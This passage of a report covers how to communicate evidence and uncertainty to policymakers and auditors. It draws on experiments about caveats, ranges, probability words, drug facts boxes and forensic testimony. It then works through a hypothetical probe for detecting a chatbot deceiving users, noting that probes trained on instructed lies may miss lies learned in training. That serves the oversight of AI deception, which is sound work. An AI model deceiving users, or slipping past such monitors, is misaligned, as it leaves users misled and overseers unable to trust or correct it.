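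In the first experiment, 83 people rated how confident the researchers were in their findings, from 0 to 100. The general caveat lowered the rating by about 14 points and the specific one by about 19. Another 81 people rated how interesting the stories were, and the caveats made no detectable difference. A later experiment used caveats from real press releases, and these had a smaller effect on perceived confidence: 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.90 and 1.18 in the first experiment. (A standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary.)

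Bott and colleagues also tested nonsense caveats, which began with "One caveat to the findings" but ended with a fact about brain activity that didn't limit the findings. Ratings of the researchers' confidence still fell by about 6 points, but they didn't fall when the same fact followed the words "In an exciting development". Bott and colleagues conclude that writers should include a caveat even if many readers won't understand it. The result is less encouraging for an auditor, who needs to know which conclusion to doubt.

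The participants answered straight after reading and judged the researchers' confidence. They were not asked whether they themselves believed that testosterone reduces empathy. Bott and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether caveats change behaviour or how long readers remember them.

Writers may leave caveats out because they fear losing coverage. To test whether caveats make coverage less likely, researchers asked 29 journalism students in a mock newsroom to pick newsworthy press releases. Some releases contained an explicit warning that the study couldn't establish cause and effect, but the students chose them about as often as the others.

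*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial of 312 real press releases from nine British press offices and the 2,257 news items that followed. The researchers randomly chose which releases would receive suggested changes. One change matched the headline and main claim to the evidence, so that "wine increases cancer risk" became "wine may increase cancer risk" if the study was observational. The other added a statement about whether the study could show causation. Press officers could reject either suggestion.

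The suggestions had small effects. News headlines matched the evidence 56 per cent of the time with suggested rewording and 52 per cent without. A statement about causation appeared in 15 per cent of news items when the team had suggested one and 10 per cent when it hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Coverage didn't fall detectably with either change. One reason for the small effects is that many press officers had begun writing more cautiously before they received any suggestions, so the groups of releases ended up quite similar.

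Adams and colleagues found much larger differences when they ignored the random groups and compared releases by what they contained. For observational studies, 56 per cent of news headlines were cautious when the release's headline was, compared with 23 per cent when it wasn't. A caveat about causation appeared in 20 per cent of news items if the release had one, and in about 1 per cent if it didn't. These comparisons are correlational, as Adams and colleagues note in their abstract. They still suggest that a writer should put the limit in the main claim, because journalists dropped a separate caveat four times out of five.

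Cautious wording may be a bigger drawback on social media than elsewhere. A field study of over two million posts about scientific findings, and an experiment, found that people shared the more uncertain messages less often. Readers can find a cautious story just as interesting and still be less likely to share it.

### A range or a warning in words

Officials sometimes worry that admitting uncertainty will make people distrust them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this with 4,249 people. In one experiment, participants read that about 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Others read that there was "some uncertainty around this estimate" and that the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

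The table gives average ratings from that experiment on a scale of 1 to 7. The experiment also covered tiger numbers in India and global warming.

| What readers saw | Perceived uncertainty | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number only | 4.14 | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Number and range | 4.78 | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Number and warning in words | 5.82 | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Across the four experiments, the warning in words lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for the range. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. Some loss of trust can be justified, since the number is uncertain. But a reader told only that a figure could be "somewhat higher or lower" has to guess by how much, and may overestimate the difference.

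Some wording was too weak to change what readers concluded. People who read that unemployment had fallen by "an estimated 116,000" thought the figure no more uncertain than people who saw it without "estimated" did.

The width of the range also made little difference to readers. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled it, people's ratings of how uncertain the number was hardly changed, perhaps because they had nothing to compare it with. Similarly, someone who sees that METR's time horizon interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to over 20 may notice that there is a range without realising that it is extremely wide.

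The team then ran an experiment on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers saw different versions of a real article. Giving the unemployment rate as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" made it seem slightly more uncertain and had no detectable effect on trust. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues later tested ranges for COVID-19 statistics on 10,519 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). They found that a range might slightly lower trust in the number but didn't affect trust in the source.

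### What "very likely" means

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Very likely", for example, means a probability over 90 per cent. In 2014, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues published a study that tested how the public understands these words, using 25 samples from 24 countries.

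Most participants took the IPCC's "very likely" to mean about 70 per cent, according to Fordham Now, the news site of Budescu's university. People generally read the IPCC's terms as closer to 50 per cent than it intended, so they took confident statements to be less certain than they were meant to be. When the numbers appeared next to the words, the share of people who correctly understood the most extreme terms doubled.

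Even then, only 40 per cent of people gave percentages that matched the IPCC's definitions, as Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for SciDev.Net. Budescu said this was because some people let their own views about the climate influence their answers, although the researchers had stressed that they weren't asking for opinions. Van der Bles and colleagues, by contrast, found that people's attitudes to immigration didn't change their reactions to uncertainty about migration figures. The tasks differed, since Budescu's participants had to supply a probability themselves.

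Budescu and colleagues found much the same pattern in every country. *Lost in translation* found that Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's definitions than British readers' were, and more varied. Both results are reasons to print the numbers, especially in a document that will be translated.

### A table of benefits and harms

The largest improvement in understanding came from the "drug facts box", a table that sets out what happened to people who took a drug and to people who didn't. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch published two trials of it in 2009. Participants saw advertisements for two drugs, with either a facts box or the usual small-print summary. According to the health site The Doctor Will See You Now, 231 adults took part in the trial on heartburn drugs and 219 in the one on heart drugs.

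Dartmouth Medicine, a magazine from the researchers' own institution, reports that 72 per cent of people with the box correctly identified how much the drug Concor reduced the risk of a heart attack. Among people without the box, 9 per cent did, and 65 per cent overestimated the benefit at least tenfold. The box also affected decisions. HCPLive quotes the researchers as saying that without the data, "most control participants made the wrong choice", whereas most people who had the data chose correctly.

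If a hypothetical advertisement claimed that a drug "cuts heart attacks by a third", a reader might think it saves a third of patients. A box comparing outcomes would show that 3 in 100 people had a heart attack without the drug and 2 in 100 with it. The equivalent for a probe would be to print its accuracy on a control task beside its accuracy on the real one.

American rules didn't require advertisements to include data on how well a drug worked, so people without the box largely had to guess. The difference between 72 and 9 per cent mainly shows how badly people guess when a document leaves out the size of the effect. The trials don't show that a table works better than a sentence with the same figures.

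### What forensic experts may not say

Experts have long overstated their findings in court. For decades, FBI examiners used microscopes to compare hairs from crime scenes with hairs from suspects. The method can show that two hairs look alike, but not that they came from the same person. In 2015 the FBI announced that its examiners had made erroneous statements in 96 per cent of 268 cases in which they had testified against a defendant. They had implied that a hair came from the defendant, cited baseless statistics or presented their own experience as proof of accuracy.

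*FBI Testimony on Microscopic Hair Analysis Contained Errors* (2015), a statement from NACDL, a defence lawyers' association that took part in the review, reports that 26 of the 28 examiners made such errors in testimony or laboratory reports. The examiners had no written standards for explaining their results in court until 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times (2015).

Cole, Weinstock Paredes and colleagues (2023), in *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis and Convicting the Innocent*, found that errors by FBI examiners were 86 per cent more common in trial testimony than in written reports. A careful written report did not stop the examiner who wrote it from overstating the result at trial. They think pressure to convict is the most plausible explanation for the difference.

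The US Department of Justice has since written rules on what its forensic experts may say. The Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Latent Print Discipline* (2020) covers fingerprints left at a scene. Examiners may conclude that two prints came from the same source, that they came from different sources, or that the comparison was inconclusive. They must not:

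- claim that a print came from one person "to the exclusion of all other sources"
- call the method infallible or claim a zero error rate
- claim 100 per cent certainty, or "reasonable scientific certainty" unless a judge or the law requires the phrase
- give a probability without relevant data
- cite the number of examinations they have done as a measure of accuracy.

An examiner may still testify to a "source identification". The rules define this as the examiner's opinion that the chance of two different sources is "negligible", but don't require the examiner to give the full definition in court. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Forensics, Justice, and the Case for Science-Based Decision Making* objects that the Department is trying to support reports of certainty with statements of uncertainty. Forensic Resources, a site for defence lawyers, welcomes the bans but argues that the permitted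 language still goes beyond the data. It also notes that the rules don't apply to state and local laboratories.

### Did the restrictions change verdicts?

Experiments with mock jurors provide little evidence that softer wording changes verdicts. In *Mock Jurors' Evaluation of Firearm Examiner Testimony*, Garrett, Scurich and Crozier (2020) had 1,420 people read about a criminal case in which an expert had compared a bullet with the defendant's gun. The expert's conclusion came in seven versions, including wording from government guidance and from judges' rulings. A "match" tripled the rate of guilty verdicts compared with an inconclusive result, and more cautious descriptions of the match didn't lower that rate. The one exception was "cannot be excluded", which only doubled the rate compared with an inconclusive result. In a second experiment with 1,260 people, cross-examining the expert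 didn't consistently help.

Garrett, Scurich and Faigman (2025), in *Ineffectiveness of the "Consistent with" Judicial Limitation on Forensic Firearm Identification Testimony*, examined another phrase that judges have favoured. Stetson University's *Words Count* (2025) quotes figures from the three researchers' work that an Illinois judge set out in a July 2025 ruling:

| The examiner's conclusion | Guilty verdicts |
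|---|---|
| The marks identify the defendant's gun | 47.3% |
| The marks are "consistent with" the gun | 47.6% |
| The examiner "cannot exclude" the gun | 32.7% |

The judge barred the examiner from giving an opinion on whether the gun was the source, instead of just requiring better wording. He cited this result, the method's subjectivity and the lack of a conclusive error rate. The prosecution could still present evidence that the cartridge cases were all .40 calibre.

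Real cases suggest the same. Cole and colleagues analysed 125 cases in which hair evidence had helped convict someone whom the courts later exonerated. State and local examiners had stayed within the FBI's standards for appropriate testimony in 61 per cent of their cases, using phrases such as "similar" and "consistent with". Wrongful convictions therefore occurred even when examiners used permitted wording. The figure can't show how much the wording mattered, because every case in the sample ended in a wrongful conviction and most involved other evidence too.

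The Department of Justice's rules may still be worth having, because the statements they forbid are false. The Department also promised to monitor its examiners' testimony, which can reveal whether examiners follow the rules but not what jurors conclude. Jurors are unlikely to enforce the rules themselves. In *A Forensic Science Informational Video Can Help Mock Jurors*, LaBat, Goldfarb and colleagues cite research showing that jurors aren't sensitive to breaches of such guidelines.

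### Why the results differ

A caveat sharply lowered ratings in Bott and colleagues' experiments, but the phrase "consistent with" did not change mock jurors' verdicts. This is because it is easier to notice that a speaker sounds cautious than to work out what that caution implies for a verdict. The design may also have contributed, since Bott's participants read stories with and without caveats and could compare them, whereas each mock juror read only one version of the conclusion. An official who receives a single report also has no other version to compare it with.

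"Consistent with" also leaves readers to work out what else would fit the evidence. "Cannot exclude" makes it clearer that other guns are possible, though neither phrase gives jurors the number of other guns. A facts box does give readers that kind of comparison, which may be why it changed people's choices.

The Justice Department's list of forbidden conclusions is addressed to experts, and a juror who never hears it can still draw any conclusion on it. Adams and colleagues did tell readers which conclusion the evidence couldn't support, for example by stating that an observational study couldn't show that wine caused a higher cancer risk. But they measured what journalists wrote, and Bott and colleagues tested only whether similar caveats affected which stories journalism students chose. Neither team measured whether naming the wrong conclusion stops readers from drawing it.

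Most participants in these experiments were members of the public. That suits research on juries, but it makes the results less useful to anyone writing for officials or auditors, who may know more about the subject and have more at stake. Ho, Budescu and colleagues, in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, extended the work on probability words to a field whose readers are often officials. As for doctors, Adams and colleagues cite a randomised trial as showing that "spin" in news influences how clinicians interpret results, though the trial's title refers to spin in journal abstracts.

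None of these experiments used a finding about AI. Readers are less familiar with a time horizon or a probe's accuracy than with an unemployment rate, so they may depend even more on being given a comparison. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study misread charts even with a tutorial, so technical readers may not supply the comparison themselves.

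## What should a finding given to a policymaker or auditor contain?

Policymakers and auditors should receive each finding with a one-page record of what the researchers tested, how often the tool is wrong and which conclusions the result doesn't support. They need this record because a deception probe, for example, can do very well in tests and still raise mostly false alarms.

### How a good probe produces mostly false alarms

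Suppose a company builds a probe to detect when its chatbot is deceiving a user. In tests, the probe catches 95 per cent of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. The company then runs it on 10,000 real conversations, of which 10 are deceptive. On average, it will get these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
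| Honest | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| Total | 109.4 | 9,890.6 | 10,000 |

The probe raises about 109 flags, and about 9 per cent of them are correct. There are 999 honest conversations for every deceptive one, so wrongly flagging even 1 per cent of the honest ones produces far more false flags than there are deceptive conversations.

In general, if the probe catches a share c of deceptive conversations and wrongly flags a share f of honest ones, and a share p of all conversations are deceptive, then

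share of flags that are right = cp / (cp + f(1 − p)).

If 1 in 100 conversations were deceptive instead of 1 in 1,000, about 49 per cent of the flags would be right, and at 1 in 10, 91 per cent would be. The probe is the same in each case, so nobody can tell from its test results alone how far to trust a flag. When 10 in 10,000 conversations are deceptive, reducing false alarms helps more than catching more of the deception. Even if the probe caught all 10, only about 9 per cent of its flags would be right, whereas cutting false alarms to 0.1 per cent would raise the figure to about half.

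The original probe could still be very useful, because a reviewer would find nearly all the deception by reading 109 conversations instead of 10,000. But if the company automatically recorded every flag as a case of deception, about 91 per cent of those records would be wrong.

Many readers would take a headline such as "New tool spots AI deception with 95% accuracy" to mean that 95 per cent of the tool's alarms are right. "Accuracy" is also the wrong word, because the probe classifies 99 per cent of the conversations correctly, and a program that never flagged anything would get 99.9 per cent right. A better sentence would be: "If 10 in every 10,000 conversations are deceptive, this probe will catch nine or ten of them, but only about 9 per cent of its alarms will be right."

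### A finding record for the probe

The record has eight fields. The test details here are imaginary, like the probe.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The probe caught 95% of deceptive test conversations and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones, so if 10 in 10,000 real conversations are deceptive, about 9% of its flags will be right. |
| Strength | Correlation only. The probe's score tends to be higher when the chatbot deceives. The test doesn't show that the probe detects an intention to deceive. |
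| System and data tested | Chatbot version 4.2, with 200 deceptive and 2,000 honest conversations in English. Testers told the chatbot when to deceive. |
| Control comparison | After training on shuffled labels, the probe caught 1% of deceptive conversations. A program that read only the text caught 70%. Both wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones. |
| Error rates | Misses 5% of deceptive conversations (3% to 9%). Wrongly flags 1% of honest ones (0.6% to 1.5%). |
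| What would overturn it | Catching less than 80% of 200 new conversations in which the chatbot deceives without instructions to do so, or wrongly flagging more than 2% of honest real conversations. |
| Conclusions it doesn't support | That a flagged conversation is probably deceptive. That the chatbot is honest if the probe raises no flags. That the probe works on other chatbots. |
| Expiry date | 30 June 2027, or sooner if the company retrains the chatbot. |

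Above these fields, the record should list who ran the test and who paid for it. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), includes potential conflicts of interest in the minimum information that evaluators should disclose.

The figures in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals, which ISED wants almost all evaluations to include. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly and the interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. Uncertainty about the probe's false alarms alone means that the share of its flags that are right could be anywhere from about 6 to 13 per cent.

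The least certain number in the record is the share of real conversations that are deceptive, which the company may not know. If the true share is 1 in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 conversations will contain one deceptive conversation on average, and more than a third of such samples will contain none. The company should therefore present the share as an assumption and also work out the result for a higher and a lower share.

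### Which fields rest on evidence?

The case for including error rates is the strongest, because outcome figures changed people's choices in the drug advertising trials. Journalists tended to keep cautious headlines and drop separate caveats, which is weaker evidence for putting the main limit in the claim itself. Nobody seems to have tested whether officials understand a label such as "correlation only", so the strength field also explains the label in plain language.

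A finding should describe the system and data tested because small differences in a test can change its result. The entry "testers told the chatbot when to deceive" matters because the UK AI Security Institute found that probes which detected lies told on instruction did much worse on lies that models had learned in training. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) describe another example in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* OpenAI reported that its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, which suggested no improvement. OpenAI had asked the models to choose one correct answer to each question. When the test's developer, SecureBio, required them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI had stated which version it used, and SecureBio published its recommended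 version only later, but a reader of OpenAI's report would have had no reason to suspect a difference.

A missing comparison can be just as misleading. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models on six chemical and biological tests, but not with people. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model was ahead on three tests and plausibly level on the other three, although the experts took a harder version of one of them. An official deciding whether the model is dangerous would learn much more from the comparison with experts.

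The most useful comparison for the probe is with the program that reads only the text. That program catches 70 per cent of deceptive conversations and the probe catches 95 per cent, so reading the chatbot's activations adds 25 percentage points. If the text-only program had also caught 95 per cent, the company would hardly need the probe.

The last three fields rest mostly on judgement. Stating in advance what would overturn a finding makes it harder for a company to explain away a bad result, but there is little evidence on whether this, or listing conclusions the finding does not support, changes what readers conclude. An expiry date makes sense because AI systems and tests change quickly, as METR found with its time-horizon tasks. But the choice of 30 June is little more than a guess. Having the finding expire after an event such as retraining is easier to defend, because the company would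 then be using the probe on a different system from the one it tested.

### What existing formats require

Most of these fields have precedents. The best-known format is the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed it as a one- to two-page document to accompany a trained model. Its nine sections include the model's intended uses, its results for different groups of people, and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted developers to list uses the model isn't suitable for, an idea inspired partly by warning labels on food and toys. One of their examples is "for use on black-and-white images only".

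Many developers write model cards but leave out the limitations. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 cards that were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in October 2022. About 74 per cent had a section on training, but only 17 per cent had one on limitations. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39 per cent had a limitations section. Software identified the sections by keywords, so these figures are approximate. In a later sample of 100 cards, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that roughly 60 per cent covered unsuitable uses, and that developers often mentioned limitations but rarely described them in depth.

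Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and the models' weekly downloads rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models. Good documentation may therefore attract users, which would give developers a reason to write it. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone read the limitations or avoided a bad use because of them.

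A saliency card describes a method instead of a model or a finding. Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Saliency Cards*, list ten attributes, such as whether a method produces the same map each time and how much the map depends on the user's settings. With integrated gradients, for example, the user chooses a baseline, which is usually black. In an X-ray, black pixels can indicate a fracture, but the method would mark them as unimportant with that baseline. Boggust and colleagues interviewed nine users of saliency methods, who had been choosing methods by popularity or familiarity. With the cards, the users considered what their task needed. The interviews don't show whether they then made better decisions.

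*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the circumstances of an evaluation. It proposes that auditors report who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who selected and paid them, and who reviewed their work, along with their assumptions, their limitations and the reasons for their choices. Staufer and colleagues compared this list with 20 evaluation reports on leading AI systems. Only seven reports specified the auditors' access or resources, and none explained what would make its findings out of date. All 20 reports came out before the audit card, so the comparison can't show whether the card helps.

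The format closest to the finding record is STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts and present it in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025). Its 28 criteria cover the exact model version, the uncertainty in the scores, a comparison with people or another suitable reference point, and what evidence would have led to a different conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM rates the quality of the reporting, not of the evaluation. A company could therefore get a high rating for a clear account of a poor test.

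Reed and colleagues, who all helped develop STREAM, applied it to the reports that companies had published on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro before the standard existed. There were seven criteria that none of the reports met. For example, none gave concrete conditions that would overturn its conclusions, though Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment, but acknowledge that others could reasonably score the reports differently.

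Two proposals from 2026 are for researchers who study the inside of models. One, a checklist from Joshi and colleagues, has seven items. Researchers write down what they measured, which of the three levels of evidence their method provides, and which level their claim requires. If the claim requires a higher level, they run a stronger experiment or weaken the claim. They also list the alternative explanations they haven't ruled out, what they varied to test the result, and where the finding stops applying. The checklist doesn't include error rates, which an auditor would need.

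Lin and Liu propose a disclosure rule for papers that make causal claims. It has five requirements:

- say in the abstract whether the claim is about a cause or only an association
- if it is about a cause, name the reasoning that gets from the results to that cause
- list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each
- test each main assumption, show how much the result depends on it, or state what would count against it
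- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

This rule would have required the researchers who studied how GPT-2 chooses between two names to state their assumption about unused routes. Readers could then have seen at once why later evidence of such a route mattered. The rule reasonably exempts papers that claim only an association, but a reader may still take "the probe detects deception" as a causal claim. Neither proposal includes a test of whether it changes what researchers write or what readers conclude.

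Newer formats include *Eval Factsheets* (2025), a questionnaire about how an evaluation works, and *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025), which proposes short summaries. In *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues argue that people have been slow to adopt forms they must fill in by hand. Their software instead collects published results and presents them differently to researchers and policymakers. It has processed about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2 per cent of the combinations of model and test, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported comparable results, about half of the comparisons showed a difference greater than the project's 5 per cent threshold. An auditor therefore has good reason to ask whether anyone else has repeated a test.

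### Policymakers and auditors need different things

A policymaker mainly needs to know which decision the finding bears on. In the example, an official might be deciding whether the company can use the probe to choose which conversations its staff read, or whether it can stop having staff read conversations at all. The record supports the first because, if the test results hold up, the flagged conversations contain nearly all the deception. It gives little support for the second, since most flags are wrong and nobody has tested the probe on deception that the chatbot wasn't told to commit.

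An auditor mainly wants to know whether they can check the finding. To do that, they need the test conversations, the score at which the probe raises a flag, and enough access to run the probe on conversations of their own. They might also check whether any test conversations were used to train the probe. This won't all fit on one page, so the record should list where to find it.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) groups policymakers and auditors together as readers who need "system-level summaries". A summary may be enough for a policymaker, but an auditor who receives only a summary has to accept the company's claims without checking them. The ten experts whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed said that auditors currently use evaluation reports more than policymakers, who have limited time and technical knowledge and often read the reports only at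 a high level.

Some details are too dangerous to publish, such as test questions about making weapons. ISED suggests giving the public, trusted bodies and the system's developer different amounts of detail. Under STREAM, a company can leave sensitive details out of its public report if it shows them to an independent body and includes a statement from that body.

When a finding arrives without a record, a policymaker should ask:

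- What would we do differently if this finding were true?
- Did the researchers test the system we are deciding about, in the way people will use it?
- How many of the tool's alarms would be right here, and how many cases would it miss?
- How does it compare with a simpler method, or with a person?
- What would have to change before we needed a new test?

An auditor should ask:

- Which version did you test, and can I run the same test?
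- What did the tool report when there was nothing to find?
- Who chose the test cases, and did you leave any results out?
- What result would have made you withdraw the claim?
- Has anyone independent of the company repeated the test?

If nobody can answer these questions, the finding may still justify commissioning a proper test, but it shouldn't be the main reason for approving a system.

### Objections to another form

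People often fill in forms without thinking. In Liang and colleagues' sample, 639 model cards had a section on environmental impact, and 542 of those had text that matched the template of an automatic model-building tool. Automatic text may be harmless, or even helpful, for a carbon emissions figure, but it is no use in a field meant for a researcher's doubts about their own result. Lin and Liu expect the same problem with their rule, and want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from routine text. A reviewer of a finding record could ask whether each entry would be equally true of any other probe, as "results may not generalise" would be and "testers told the chatbot when to deceive" would not.

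Long caveats also go unread, and even short ones may have no effect, as when the language model in Yoo's experiment cited evidence from the wrong case. The first sentence of the probe's record therefore gives the 9 per cent figure, so that an official who reads nothing else will still know that most of the alarms are false.

A more serious worry is that a company could list a limit, sell the product for the use that the limit rules out, and later cite the record in its defence. It could also fill in the record dishonestly. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests, and the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for years. Having to fill in a record wouldn't have stopped either company. Regulators therefore need to let auditors choose some of the tests, and to make clear that disclosing a limit doesn't excuse ignoring it.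 ISED warns that overly rigid reporting rules can encourage companies to game them.

Finally, caution can delay useful action. Orgad and colleagues argue that researchers should judge interpretability work partly by the decisions it makes possible, and that in policy it should offer a less disruptive option than blunt measures such as pausing a system's release. An official who saw only that 91 per cent of the probe's flags were wrong might reject the probe, although a flagged conversation is about 87 times as likely to be deceptive as one chosen at random. Orgad and colleagues don't measure how much useful work caution has prevented, but the danger is real enough that a record should state a finding's legitimate use as clearly as its limits.

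Their own checklist also calls for researchers to identify their audience, propose a concrete action, try it out where possible, test it in realistic conditions and compare it with simpler methods. Researchers who have done this already have most of what the record requires. Writing it down needn't take long, since the detailed model cards in Liang and colleagues' experiment took about 40 minutes each. Running a skipped control comparison takes much longer, but without one the researchers don't know how well their tool works.

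Sometimes an official has to act before the evidence is complete. How much evidence they need should depend on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily they could reverse the decision. The company could have staff start reading the flagged conversations now, because a false alarm takes only a few minutes of someone's time. Before it lets the probe replace those staff, it should test the probe on cases where the model deceives without being told to.
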